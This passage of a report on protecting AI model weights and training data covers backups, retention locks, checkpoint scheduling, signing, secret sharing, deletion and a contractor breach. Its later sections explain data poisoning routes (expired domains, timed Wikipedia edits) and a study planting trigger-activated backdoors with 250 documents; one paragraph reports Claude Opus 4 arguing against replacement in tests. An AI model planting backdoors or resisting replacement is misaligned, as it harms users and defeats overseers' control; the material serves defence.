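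A snapshot preserves a whole storage volume as it was at one moment. To take one, the storage system records which disk blocks are in use rather than copying them. This usually takes only seconds. If a program later changes or deletes a file, the system keeps the old blocks and writes any new data elsewhere. Ordinary users cannot alter a snapshot, but the storage administrator can delete it, along with the volume it belongs to. A snapshot also shares its disks with the original, so a fire could destroy both.

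Snapshots of office documents take up little space because most files stay the same from day to day. Snapshots of checkpoints take up far more because almost every number changes from one checkpoint to the next. If a cluster saves a 14-terabyte checkpoint every hour and the owner keeps hourly snapshots for a week, the snapshots will retain 2,352 terabytes, most of which the clean-up program has already deleted from the live directory. A better approach is to move a few selected checkpoints to a separate volume and take snapshots only of that volume.

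Cloud storage services offer a stronger protection, the retention lock. The owner gives a file a date, and the service rejects any request to delete the file before then. Amazon S3 has two modes. In governance mode, an account with a special permission can override the lock, so an attacker who captures such an account can too. In compliance mode, not even the customer's most powerful administrator can delete the file early or move the date earlier. According to Amazon's documentation, the only way to delete the file before its date is to close the customer's entire account. Microsoft's and Google's clouds have comparable locks.

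If nobody can override a lock, data locked by mistake can't be deleted either. Suppose a misconfigured program puts a one-year lock on every hourly checkpoint. After a month, the owner has about 10,000 terabytes that she cannot delete, which cost $200,000 a month to store at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month. An irrevocable lock can also conflict with a legal duty to delete personal data. It makes sense to test a new rule in governance mode and to reserve compliance mode for copies the owner has chosen individually.

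Locks don't prevent every attack. S3 locks a particular version of a file, so an attacker can still upload a newer version under the same name, and whoever restores the file has to pick the right one. On storage that a company runs itself, an administrator may be able to end a lock early by setting the clock forward, unless the device has its own tamper-resistant clock. A lock on the file also doesn't protect its encryption key, which an attacker may delete to make the file unreadable.

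Putting the locked copies in a separate account closes the gap that Amazon's exception leaves. The backup account should have its own administrators and login system, so that an intruder who takes over the company's main user directory gets no access to it. The production system can only add files to the account, and closing it or loosening its rules requires multi-party authorisation. To destroy the copies, an attacker would have to deceive or recruit enough approvers, or attack the cloud provider itself. If both accounts are with the same provider, a serious fault or a billing dispute could still cut the owner off from both.

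With write-once tape, the drive and the cartridge prevent data from being overwritten. LTO, the most common tape format, includes write-once cartridges. An LTO-9 cartridge holds 18 terabytes without compression, enough for a full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model, and a drive working at its top speed of 400 megabytes per second writes 14 terabytes in just under ten hours. All of G-Drive would have fitted on 48 such cartridges. An attacker on the network would have to tamper with the drive's own software to erase a cartridge, but someone with physical access could destroy it with a strong magnet or fire.

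An offline copy sits on media with no network connection, a separation called an air gap. A tape in a robotic library doesn't qualify, because the robot will load it whenever a computer sends the right command. Once someone removes the tape and locks it in a safe at another site, an attacker has to go there or find an accomplice who can.

The air gap disappears whenever staff connect the media to write a new copy. An intruder who controls the backup computer can wait for that moment and then erase a rewritable drive or write corrupted data to it. Owners can guard against this by alternating between two sets of media, so that one set is always disconnected, and by using write-once cartridges for the offline copies. Staff also have to carry and catalogue the media. Owners need to keep a compatible working drive as well, because tape drives read only some generations of cartridge. LTO-10 drives,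 for example, cannot read cartridges from the previous generation, LTO-9.

### The 3-2-1 rule

A widely used rule of thumb, popularised by the photographer Peter Krogh, is to keep three copies of the data, including the original, on two kinds of storage, with one copy at another site. The second kind of storage protects against a flaw that affects every device of one type, and the second site protects against fire.

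The 3-2-1 backup rule is older than most ransomware and doesn't mention attackers. If three copies at three sites are all online and one administrator's password can delete them, an attacker who steals that password can destroy every copy. Backup vendors have therefore extended the rule to 3-2-1-1-0, where the extra 1 stands for one immutable or offline copy and the 0 for no errors in test restores.

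A developer could satisfy the longer rule with a live copy in the training cluster, a locked copy in a separate cloud account in another region, and a write-once tape in a distant safe. The number of copies matters less than whether a single event can destroy them all. PocketOS had backups, but a command aimed at the volume also affected them. Kyoto's second storage area was controlled by the same program that damaged the first. The developer should encrypt the protected copies, because thieves may target them too, and store the encryption keys elsewhere.

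### What to save

A backup that contains only the weights may be useless, because running the model also requires several small files that are easy to overlook. Resuming an interrupted training run requires much more.

| Item | Needed to run the model | Needed to resume training | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | The owner has to train the model again. |
| Architecture settings | Yes | Yes | Engineers have to work out how the numbers fit together. |
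| Tokenizer (the table that splits text into tokens) | Yes | Yes | The model receives the wrong numbers for each word and produces nonsense. |
| Serving code and prompt format | Yes | No | The model may run but answer badly. |
| Optimiser state | No | Yes | Training can continue, but may be unstable at first. |
| Step count and learning-rate schedule | No | Yes | The run may change the weights by too much or too little at each step. |
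| Training data and the position reached in them | No | Yes | The run repeats some text and skips other text. |
| State of the random-number generators | No | Yes | Training continues but doesn't follow exactly the same path. |
| Training code, settings and library versions | No | Yes | The checkpoint may not load, or the run may behave differently. |
| Decryption keys, stored separately | Yes | Yes | Nobody can read the encrypted files. |

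Most of these items are small enough to include in every backup. Training data are bulkier, and a developer who scraped them from the web cannot recover them all by scraping again, because many pages will have changed or vanished.

Large clusters save a checkpoint as multiple files. Many chips write their own pieces at the same time, and all the pieces have to come from the same training step. If the backup program starts copying while the cluster is still writing, it may combine pieces from two different steps. The cluster can prevent this by writing a small marker file after every piece is complete, and the backup program then copies only checkpoints that have the marker.

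### How often to save

Saving a checkpoint can interrupt training, and every failure throws away the work done since the last one. Frequent checkpoints increase the first cost and reduce the second. Let *w* be the time training stops for each save, *F* the average time between failures and *T* the time between saves. A failure strikes, on average, halfway through an interval, so the share of time lost is about

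*w*/*T* + *T*/(2*F*).

The first term falls as *T* grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the standard estimate of the best interval:

*T* = √(2 × *w* × *F*).

John Young published this formula in 1974. Meta's 419 interruptions in 54 days average about one every three hours. If a save takes 1 minute and a failure occurs every 180 minutes, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180) = √360, or about 19 minutes.

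| Interval | Time lost to saving | Time lost to repeated work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20% | 1.4% | 21.4% |
| 19 minutes | 5.3% | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| 60 minutes | 1.7% | 16.7% | 18.3% |

The estimate assumes that failures occur at random and that a save is short compared with the time between failures. It leaves out the time to restart the cluster, which adds to the loss but doesn't depend on the interval between saves. Doubling the number of chips roughly halves the time between failures, which shortens the best interval between saves to about 13 minutes and raises the loss to about 15 percent.

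Losing a tenth of an expensive run is a strong reason to save faster, but writing 14 terabytes in one minute already requires storage that can absorb 233 gigabytes per second. Many training programs instead copy the checkpoint to ordinary memory, resume training and write the copy to disk in the background. If this cuts the pause to 5 seconds, the best interval between checkpoints falls to about five and a half minutes and the total loss to 3 percent. The storage then has to absorb only about 42 gigabytes per second, but continuously.

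These checkpoints let a training run recover from crashes. A cluster that repeatedly trains for 19 minutes and saves for 1 minute writes 72 checkpoints a day, about a petabyte of data, and has to delete most of them within hours. The checkpoints are also kept on fast storage that the cluster's administrators can reach, so an attacker with their access could delete them all. Protected copies guard against that rarer disaster, and the owner can make them much less often.

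Suppose a training run costs $1 million a day and an attacker destroys all the live checkpoints. An owner who makes a protected copy every week loses an average of three and a half days of work, worth $3.5 million. With a daily copy, the average loss is $500,000. One tape drive can write a 14-terabyte checkpoint in ten hours, and the cartridge costs very little compared with the run, so a daily copy seems well worth making. Some copies should stay in a safe for months, in case someone tampers with the run and nobody notices until much later.

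### Checking that a copy is good

A copy may be incomplete, corrupted or altered, and its owner may find out only when she needs it. The basic check uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint like the one that attestation uses for software. The owner records the hash when she saves the file, calculates it again from the copy, and compares the two. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits for a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash.

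The training program should calculate the hash while the checkpoint is still in memory, because a hash calculated after a disk has corrupted the file will match the corrupted file. Even then, the hash cannot show whether a defective chip or a saboteur had already corrupted the values.

For a checkpoint with many files, the program lists every file and its hash in a manifest. The manifest can also record the run name, training step and date, so that nobody can pass off an older checkpoint as the current one. An attacker who can change both the files and the manifest could enter new hashes, so the owner signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot make a new one. The private key has to stay off the training cluster, ideally in a hardware security module, because an intruder who can use it can sign altered weights.

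The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a specification for signing models in 2025. Its software hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest and saves the signed manifest as a separate file. This leaves the model unchanged and works with any format. Developers can sign with their own key or certificate, or use Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to an online identity and records it in a public log. The log suits published models, but a company that wants to keep a model's existence secret should use its own key.

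Signatures also help companies check models they get from outsiders. In *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies that download an open-weight model to check its signature before testing its behaviour, and to record an unsigned model as an open risk. Behavioural tests can easily miss a small change. In an experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger, by altering about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters. A hash would have exposed the change at once if the owner had a trustworthy record of the original.

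Even a perfect match proves only that the copy is identical to what the owner saved. She may have saved the wrong files, or lost a key or a program that she needs to use them. A trial restore is the only way to find out:

1. A team fetches the copy from the tape or the locked account, following the same procedure and getting the same approvals as in a real emergency. It may not borrow anything from the live cluster.
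2. On an isolated machine, the team checks the signature and the hashes before opening any file. This order is important because some checkpoints use Pickle, a format that can run hidden code when a program loads the file.
3. The team decrypts the weights, loads the model and gives it a fixed set of prompts. It compares the results with recorded ones, allowing for small rounding differences between chips.
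4. To test whether a run can resume, the team continues training for a few hundred steps and compares the model's errors with those from the original run at the same steps.

The fourth step is expensive because a 14-terabyte checkpoint fills the memory of at least 73 chips with 192 gigabytes each, and training needs more memory for its calculations. A company could test the whole procedure every month on a small model and less often on the full checkpoint, for instance after a major change to the training software.

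The team should also measure how long a restore takes. Reading 14 terabytes from a single tape takes almost ten hours, and transferring it over a 10-gigabit network connection takes about three hours under ideal conditions. On a cluster that costs $1 million a day, ten idle hours cost more than $400,000. It may be worth splitting the checkpoint across several tapes and reading them in parallel. Another option is to keep the locked cloud copy close enough to the cluster to reload quickly, and leave the tape in the safe in case the cloud copy fails.

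## How many copies to keep

Backups protect a model from loss but give thieves more targets. RAND cites examples from outside AI. Uber kept backups of user databases in a less secure environment, where attackers found them. A laptop stolen from a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee held records on 17.5 million veterans and serving soldiers. At AI companies, RAND is concerned about local copies made by researchers and checkpoints forgotten after training.

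RAND wants companies to hold few copies and to know where each one is. Under its SL2 benchmark, a company keeps the weights only on servers and either blocks improper copies or regularly searches its network for them. At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research and production, and researchers cannot simply make another copy. RAND's 2024 announcement listed centralisation first among measures that few companies had adopted but all could adopt within a year. RAND doesn't recommend a number of copies for surviving a disaster, because its study doesn't cover availability. SL1 includes "backup and recovery tools", but their stated purpose is to remove compromised devices and accounts quickly.

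### The arithmetic of extra copies

Suppose that in any year each copy has a 1 percent chance of being stolen and a 2 percent chance of being destroyed. These numbers are invented. If the events are independent and the owner does not replace lost copies during the year, *n* copies give

chance of theft = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

chance of total loss = 0.02ⁿ.

| Copies | Theft | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
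| 2 | 2% | 400 in a million |
| 3 | 3% | 8 in a million |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.2 in a million |

Each extra copy adds about one percentage point to the risk of theft, while the reduction in the risk of loss soon becomes tiny. With these numbers, a second copy is worth having if losing the model would be at least half as bad as having it stolen. A third is worth having only if losing the model would be at least 25 times as bad as having it stolen, which few owners of a dangerous model would believe.

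Replacing lost copies promptly is often better than adding more. If the owner keeps two copies and replaces a lost one within a week, she loses the model only if the other copy fails during that week. The chance of this is about 15 in a million per year, which is not much worse than with three copies that nobody checks. The risk of theft stays at 2 percent.

### Splitting the key

An owner who encrypts the copies faces the same dilemma with the key. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes this dilemma. Keeping the key in one well-guarded place is the most secure against theft, but a computer failure, a sudden death or sabotage can make it inaccessible. Keeping copies of the key in several places makes betrayal and break-ins more likely.

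Shamir's solution, secret sharing, divides the key into *n* shares. Any *k* of them can rebuild the key, while *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it. Shamir compares the idea with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only if at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, they would need 462 locks and each scientist would carry 252 keys, whereas with secret sharing each carries one number. G. R. Blakley published a different method in the same year as Shamir.

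The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not. A toy example with the key 7 shows how any two of three people can rebuild it:

1. The owner picks a prime number larger than both the key and the number of shares, such as 11. In all the calculations, only the remainder after division by 11 counts.
2. She picks a random slope, say 5, which gives the line *q*(*x*) = 7 + 5*x*. The key is the value of the line at *x* = 0.
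3. She hands out the values at 1, 2 and 3. These are 12, 17 and 22, which leave the remainders 1, 6 and 0.
4. Later, the first two holders combine their shares. The slope is 6 − 1 = 5, so the value at 0 is 1 − 5 = −4, which is the same as 7 when only remainders count.

On his own, the first holder knows only that the line has the value 1 at *x* = 1. For each possible key from 0 to 10, exactly one slope fits this, and all the slopes are equally likely, so his share doesn't help him guess the key. To require three people, the owner uses a parabola instead of a line. In general, requiring *k* people takes a random polynomial of degree *k* − 1. Each share of a 32-byte key is about 32 bytes. A company could split the weights themselves this way, but every share would be as large as the whole file.

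### Choosing the number of shares

Now suppose the owner keeps three encrypted copies of the weights and that each share of the key has the same yearly risks as a copy, 1 percent for theft and 2 percent for loss. A thief needs one of the files and enough shares. If the key requires two of three shares, the chance that a thief gets at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

Multiplying this by the 3 percent chance of stealing a file gives about 9 in a million. The chance of losing at least two shares, and with them the key, is

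3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%.

The following table compares this arrangement with others. All figures are chances in a million per year.

| Protection of the three copies | Theft of readable weights | Loss of all files | Loss of the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | 29,700 | 8 | Not applicable |
| One key with one holder | 297 | 8 | 20,000 |
| Three full copies of the key | 882 | 8 | 8 |
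| Any 2 of 3 shares | 9 | 8 | 1,184 |
| Any 2 of 5 shares | 29 | 8 | Under 1 |
| Any 3 of 5 shares | 0.3 | 8 | 78 |

An owner who splits the key into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it, is about 150 times more likely to lose the key than all the files. Splitting it into five shares, with any two still enough, nearly eliminates the risk of losing the key, because four holders would have to lose their shares. Theft becomes somewhat more likely but is still about a thousand times less likely than with three unencrypted copies. Keeping six encrypted copies instead of three would then raise the risk of theft only from 29 to 57 in a million.

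The choice also determines how many people it takes to cause harm. If any two of the five shares can rebuild the key, two dishonest holders can rebuild it together, while a saboteur has to destroy four shares to make it unrecoverable. If three shares are needed, rebuilding the key takes three dishonest holders, and a saboteur has to destroy only three shares. An owner who fears theft more than loss would do better with three of five.

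Shares can also leak one by one over many years. If the owner never changes them, a thief has about a 7.5 percent chance of collecting two of the five shares within ten years. Shamir recommends periodically drawing a new polynomial for the same key and issuing new shares, because shares from different polynomials can't be combined to recover the key. If the owner does this every year and the holders destroy their old shares, the thief's ten-year chance falls to about 1 percent. She can replace lost shares at the same time.

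Secret sharing protects only stored copies, not the unencrypted weights in a serving system. The computer that rebuilds the key briefly holds all of it, so the holders should use a hardware security module or an isolated machine for this step.

### When one cause destroys several copies

These calculations assume that the copies fail independently, but a single administrator, a vendor's faulty update or a fire may destroy all three.

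Even a small shared risk can outweigh all the others. Suppose one in twenty losses comes from an event that destroys every copy at once. Each copy still has a 2 percent chance of being lost in a year, but 0.1 percentage points of that risk is now shared. The chance of losing all three copies in a year rises from 8 in a million to about 1,007 in a million. Adding seven more copies would reduce it only to about 1,000 in a million.

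Shared passwords are one such cause. RAND describes how NotPetya, a program that wiped computers around the world, extracted passwords from one machine's memory and used them to get into others. The estimated total cost was more than $10 billion.

Shared causes have the opposite effect on theft. If all three copies are behind the same guards and the same login, a thief who can reach one can probably reach the others, so the second and third hardly add to the risk of theft, which stays near 1 percent instead of rising to 3. This is an advantage of RAND's centralisation, but it also leaves the risk of total loss near 2 percent. Encryption can help avoid this trade-off, because the owner can spread encrypted backups over different sites and vendors without giving anyone there the key.

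It is even more important to keep the shares of the key apart. If all five holders save their shares in the same password manager, one breach exposes the key and one failure can destroy it. Experts told RAND that some people have "break glass" access to every encryption key, for emergencies or legal compliance, and that some of these people work in departments with little technical knowledge. If a thief has a 1 percent chance each year of getting the key through one such person, the risk of theft under the two-of-five arrangement is about ten times higher than the table shows.

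The owner can find these connections by listing, for each pair of copies or shares, the people, passwords, products and buildings that could destroy both. At Kyoto University, the list would have included the backup program.

### Old checkpoints and retired models

The longer a copy is kept, the more likely it is to be stolen at some point. A copy with a 1 percent risk of theft each year has a 9.6 percent chance of being stolen within ten years. Most checkpoints stop being useful long before then. Engineers can use last week's checkpoint to undo sabotage, but they will rarely need one from the middle of a training run that ended two years ago.

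One reasonable schedule is to keep a full checkpoint for each day of the past month, and only the weights for each month of the past year. For a trillion-parameter model, with 14 terabytes per full checkpoint and 2 terabytes for the weights alone, this takes 30 × 14 + 12 × 2 = 444 terabytes and costs about $8,900 a month at an assumed $20 per terabyte. That is a small cost for a large developer, so the main reason to keep fewer copies is the risk of theft.

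Deleting finished models is harder to justify. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has released, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic calls this a small, low-cost step. Storing three copies of a 2-terabyte file would cost about $120 a month at the same assumed price. Keeping models in service costs much more, and Anthropic says this cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models.

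Anthropic gives four reasons for being careful about retiring models. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and researchers can still learn from old ones. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and sometimes misbehaved when it had no acceptable way to object. The last reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic presents preserving models as a way to reduce these downsides, but its announcement includes no test of whether promising to preserve them changes how they behave.

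Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model and developers can request access, but the company does not promise the same for every model. Keeping a model in service is less secure than only storing it, because the weights must be unencrypted on machines connected to the internet, whereas stored weights can stay encrypted and offline.

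The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's promise to preserve its model weights lasts only as long as the company does. He suggests that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over the weights, at least until it is safe to publish them. A successor would need the key as well as the files, so Anthropic could give some shares of the key to outside trustees in advance. It would have to choose them carefully, since every trustee is another person a spy could approach.

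Anthropic's commitment does not specify how many copies it will keep or how it will protect them. It also does not cover intermediate checkpoints and experimental versions that were never in significant use, so the company remains free to delete those.

### Deleting copies for good

A forgotten copy is worse than no copy, because a thief may find it but the owner can't restore a model from a copy they don't know exists. If each of ten forgotten copies has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen that year is almost 10 percent.

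Ordinary deletion leaves a file's contents on the disk until something overwrites them. Overwriting the file may not be enough on a solid-state drive, which often writes new data to different memory cells and leaves the old ones intact for a while. RAND notes several cases of companies discarding drives without erasing them properly.

An owner who has encrypted the weights from the start can instead destroy the key, which also makes locked and forgotten copies unreadable. *Beyond Algorithmic Proofs* (2025) describes SEER, a tool that uses code adapted from the Babuk ransomware to do something similar to existing files. It encrypts a file with a temporary key, overwrites the original and erases the key from memory. Traces of a file that was stored unencrypted may survive the overwriting, so it is safer never to write the weights to a disk unencrypted.

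Secret sharing makes deliberate deletion harder for the same reason it makes accidental loss less likely. If any two of five shares can recover the key, the key is gone only once at least four holders have destroyed theirs. Shamir adds that a departing employee's share counts as deleted only if the employee can no longer access it either.

Proving to somebody else that data are gone is harder still. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested methods for small devices that may contain malicious software. The earliest, from 2010, works like this:

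1. The verifier sends the device a stream of random data as large as the device's entire memory.
2. The device has to store all of it, which leaves no room for the old contents.
3. The device calculates a keyed fingerprint of the random data and returns it. The key is the last part of the stream, so the device can't begin the calculation early and throw away data as they arrive.
4. The verifier compares the answer with its own calculation.

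Later methods send less data. The verifier sends a short random number, and the device fills its memory with values calculated from it. The verifier then asks for some of these values and gives the device too little time to recalculate them. One of these methods takes time proportional to the square of the memory size, while a faster one can prove erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

Most of the methods also assume that the device gets no outside help, since a second computer could store the random data for it. Protocols published in 2024 drop this assumption by timing the device's responses, which rules out a distant helper. In one example with 8 kilobytes of memory and 71 timed rounds, they guarantee that 90 percent of the memory is erased, with at most a one in 1,000 chance that an attacker cheats successfully.

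Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven protocols on three microcontrollers, the largest with 440 kilobytes of memory. All seven were feasible, though slow devices needed several seconds, and none was best in every setting. Weight files are millions of times larger than that memory. If a protocol guaranteed that 90 percent of a 20-terabyte drive was erased, the remaining tenth could still hold a complete 2-terabyte model. The protocols also aren't designed to defeat a forensic laboratory that has the device. If a drive once held unencrypted weights, shredding it in front of witnesses is more convincing evidence that they are gone.

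Even a perfect proof of deletion covers only one device, and no known technique can show that no other copy exists, so an inspector has to rely on records. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires a company to approve and record every full copy of the weights. The inspector can compare that list with the drives and keys the company has destroyed and search the network for unlisted files, but the list will not include copies made by a thief.

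## Protecting training data

Training data come from public websites, publishers' archives and contractors' laptops, so other people often have copies. RAND gives this lack of exclusive control as a reason for studying weights first. Stolen data are also less useful than stolen weights, because the thief still has to pay for the computing power to train a model.

Training data are also bulkier than weights. A trillion-parameter model needs 20 trillion tokens by the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. At about four bytes per token, that is 80 terabytes of plain text, 40 times the size of the weights. Many programs have to read the text to filter it, count it and run small experiments on it. Researchers can often use weights through an interface that returns only answers, but to find out why a model misspells Welsh place names, for example, they have to look at the text itself.

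Large file sizes protect training data from theft less well than they protect model weights. Half of a weight file is nearly useless, but half of a dataset may be worth about half as much as the whole, and a thief can pick out the valuable part. A collection of 100,000 expert-written examples at 10 kilobytes each takes up 1 gigabyte, so a thief could copy all of it out in a day under an egress limit of 1 gigabyte a day.

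### What each kind is worth

The damage from theft or loss depends on the kind of data. In the table, "training environments" are simulated offices, websites and programming projects where a model practises tasks, along with the programs that mark its work.

| Kind of data | If a thief copies it | If the owner loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Little harm, since most of it is public, though the selection reveals how the developer filters | Months of collecting, and some pages will have vanished |
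| Licensed works | Claims from publishers for breach of contract | Usually a second delivery, if the licence still runs |
| User data | Exposure of private conversations, lawsuits and fines | No replacement, because users won't repeat old conversations |
| Expert-written examples | A rival gets free what the developer paid for | The developer pays again and waits |
| Training environments | A rival gets the tasks and the marking programs | Engineers have to rebuild them, and new scores may not be comparable with old ones |

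User data differ from other training data because most of the harm from exposure falls on people outside the company. Those people may not know who can see their data. Two ChatGPT users allege in a proposed class action that staff at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Employees may also not know who can see theirs. Landymore (2026), in *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up*, reports that a Meta programme collecting data from employees' computers for training led to an internal leak.

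Attackers can also sometimes reconstruct private details of the training data from a finished model's answers, a technique known as model inversion. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends replacing sensitive details with realistic invented ones where possible. The model then cannot reveal a person's real phone number, for example, because the number was never in its training data.

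### The breach at Mercor

Developers buy many of their expert-written examples from contractors. Mercor, one of the largest, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists. Its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Mercor's annualised revenue reached $500 million by September 2025, up from $100 million six months earlier, which gives a rough idea of what developers spend on such data.

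In March 2026 Mercor was affected by an attack on LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. A criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and used it to obtain a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials. The group then published two altered versions of the library, which collected passwords and keys from the computers that ran them. LiteLLM dates these versions to 24 March, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*, while The Next Web gives 27 March.

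According to The Next Web, the altered versions were online for about 40 minutes. Programmers and their automated systems download LiteLLM 97 million times a month. At that average rate, there would be about 90,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though some would have been of older, clean versions.

Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. It is less certain what the intruders took. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data, and Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the claim. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, gives the claimed amount as hundreds of gigabytes, while Nolan gives it as up to 4 terabytes.

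Using court filings and the hackers' claims, The Next Web breaks the larger figure down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about 3 terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. The stolen data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people.

AI developers were more worried that their methods had been exposed. Mercor's files may have shown how its clients select data, instruct the experts and train their models. This is plausible because the samples that Lapsus$ published appeared to include Slack messages and internal support tickets, where a contractor's staff might well discuss a client's instructions. However, Nolan describes the reports of stolen client datasets as unconfirmed.

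PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed to the Wall Street Journal that Meta had paused its work with Mercor and begun an investigation. OpenAI also investigated but kept its projects running. As of early April, Anthropic had not commented publicly. By 23 April, plaintiffs had filed at least seven class actions, whose claims Mercor strongly disputes.

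The breach seems to have done Mercor limited commercial damage. In *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, Dina (2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta's business because of the breach, but still lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. By July the company was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation the previous October. If a breach does so little harm to a contractor's business, developers probably can't rely on market pressure to improve security and will have to write their requirements into contracts.

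Contractors also work for rivals, so their staff can take secrets with them. In 2025 Scale AI sued its competitor Mercor, alleging that a former Scale executive had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents and shared them with Mercor, his new employer, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025). Mercor also wants more Chinese AI developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The founders of Scale AI and another rival, Micro1, have criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that Mercor's chief executive denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

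A developer can reduce its exposure by giving each contractor only the tasks it needs, without the model's name or purpose. The contract can require the contractor to store each client's data separately, delete it after delivery, and wait a few days before installing new versions of free software. This delay would have kept out the altered LiteLLM, but urgent security fixes need an exception.

### Why silent changes can be worse than deletion

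If someone deletes a training file, the next job that needs it stops with an error, and the owner can restore the file from a backup. If someone alters the file instead, the job still runs, and the model trains on the altered version. Backups made after the change also contain the altered version.

Suppose a training run costs $1 million a day and lasts 90 days. Deleting training data costs the owner $2 million if it stops the cluster for two days. If someone alters the data and the owner discovers this only after the run, the owner may have to train the model again for $90 million, and customers may already have used the faulty one. Deletion is worse only when no good copy of the data survives, which is most serious for user data and for web pages that no longer exist.

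Deliberately planting harmful examples in training data is known as data poisoning. The attacker doesn't have to break into the developer's systems, because the developer will collect the examples from the web. NSA, CISA and FBI describe two ways to do this:

- Some datasets are lists of web addresses rather than copies of the pages. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and put new content there. Enough control for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and for one dataset of images it cost as little as $60.
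- Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker can edit pages shortly before a snapshot, so that the edits are saved before anyone reverts them. Researchers estimated that this could poison up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. This implied that an attacker would need more poisoned samples for larger models, which train on more data. To test this assumption, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

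The researchers trained each model size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random. They trained every combination three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Each model answered 300 prompts with and without the trigger. An attack counted as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, was more than 50 higher in the answers with the trigger.

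The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. If poisoning required 0.1 percent of the training data, as previously assumed, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 such documents for the largest model.

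Two further experiments by Souly and colleagues supported the result. In one, they taught a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Success in both experiments depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Fine-tuning data often come from contractors, so an infiltrator at a company like Mercor might be able to add the necessary examples, although researchers know less about how practical that is.

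The number 250 may not apply to larger models or real attacks. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, about one seventy-fifth the size of Kimi K2. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and a backdoor that makes an agent steal files in certain circumstances may need more examples. The documents were also put straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker has to get them past the developer's filters, and an ordinary quality filter would probably reject several hundred random tokens.

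The study also did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

Even with these limits, the result undermines a suggestion NSA, CISA and FBI made five months earlier, to add more clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples. In the experiment, the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest and were just as vulnerable. Training on clean data after the poisoning may help, but mixing in more clean data does not seem to. Developers should put more effort into keeping poisoned data out of the training set.

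### A protected pipeline

The agencies wrote their guidance mainly for organisations that use AI, but much of it also suits companies that train large models. Combined with separate accounts and permissions for each stage, it gives a pipeline like this:

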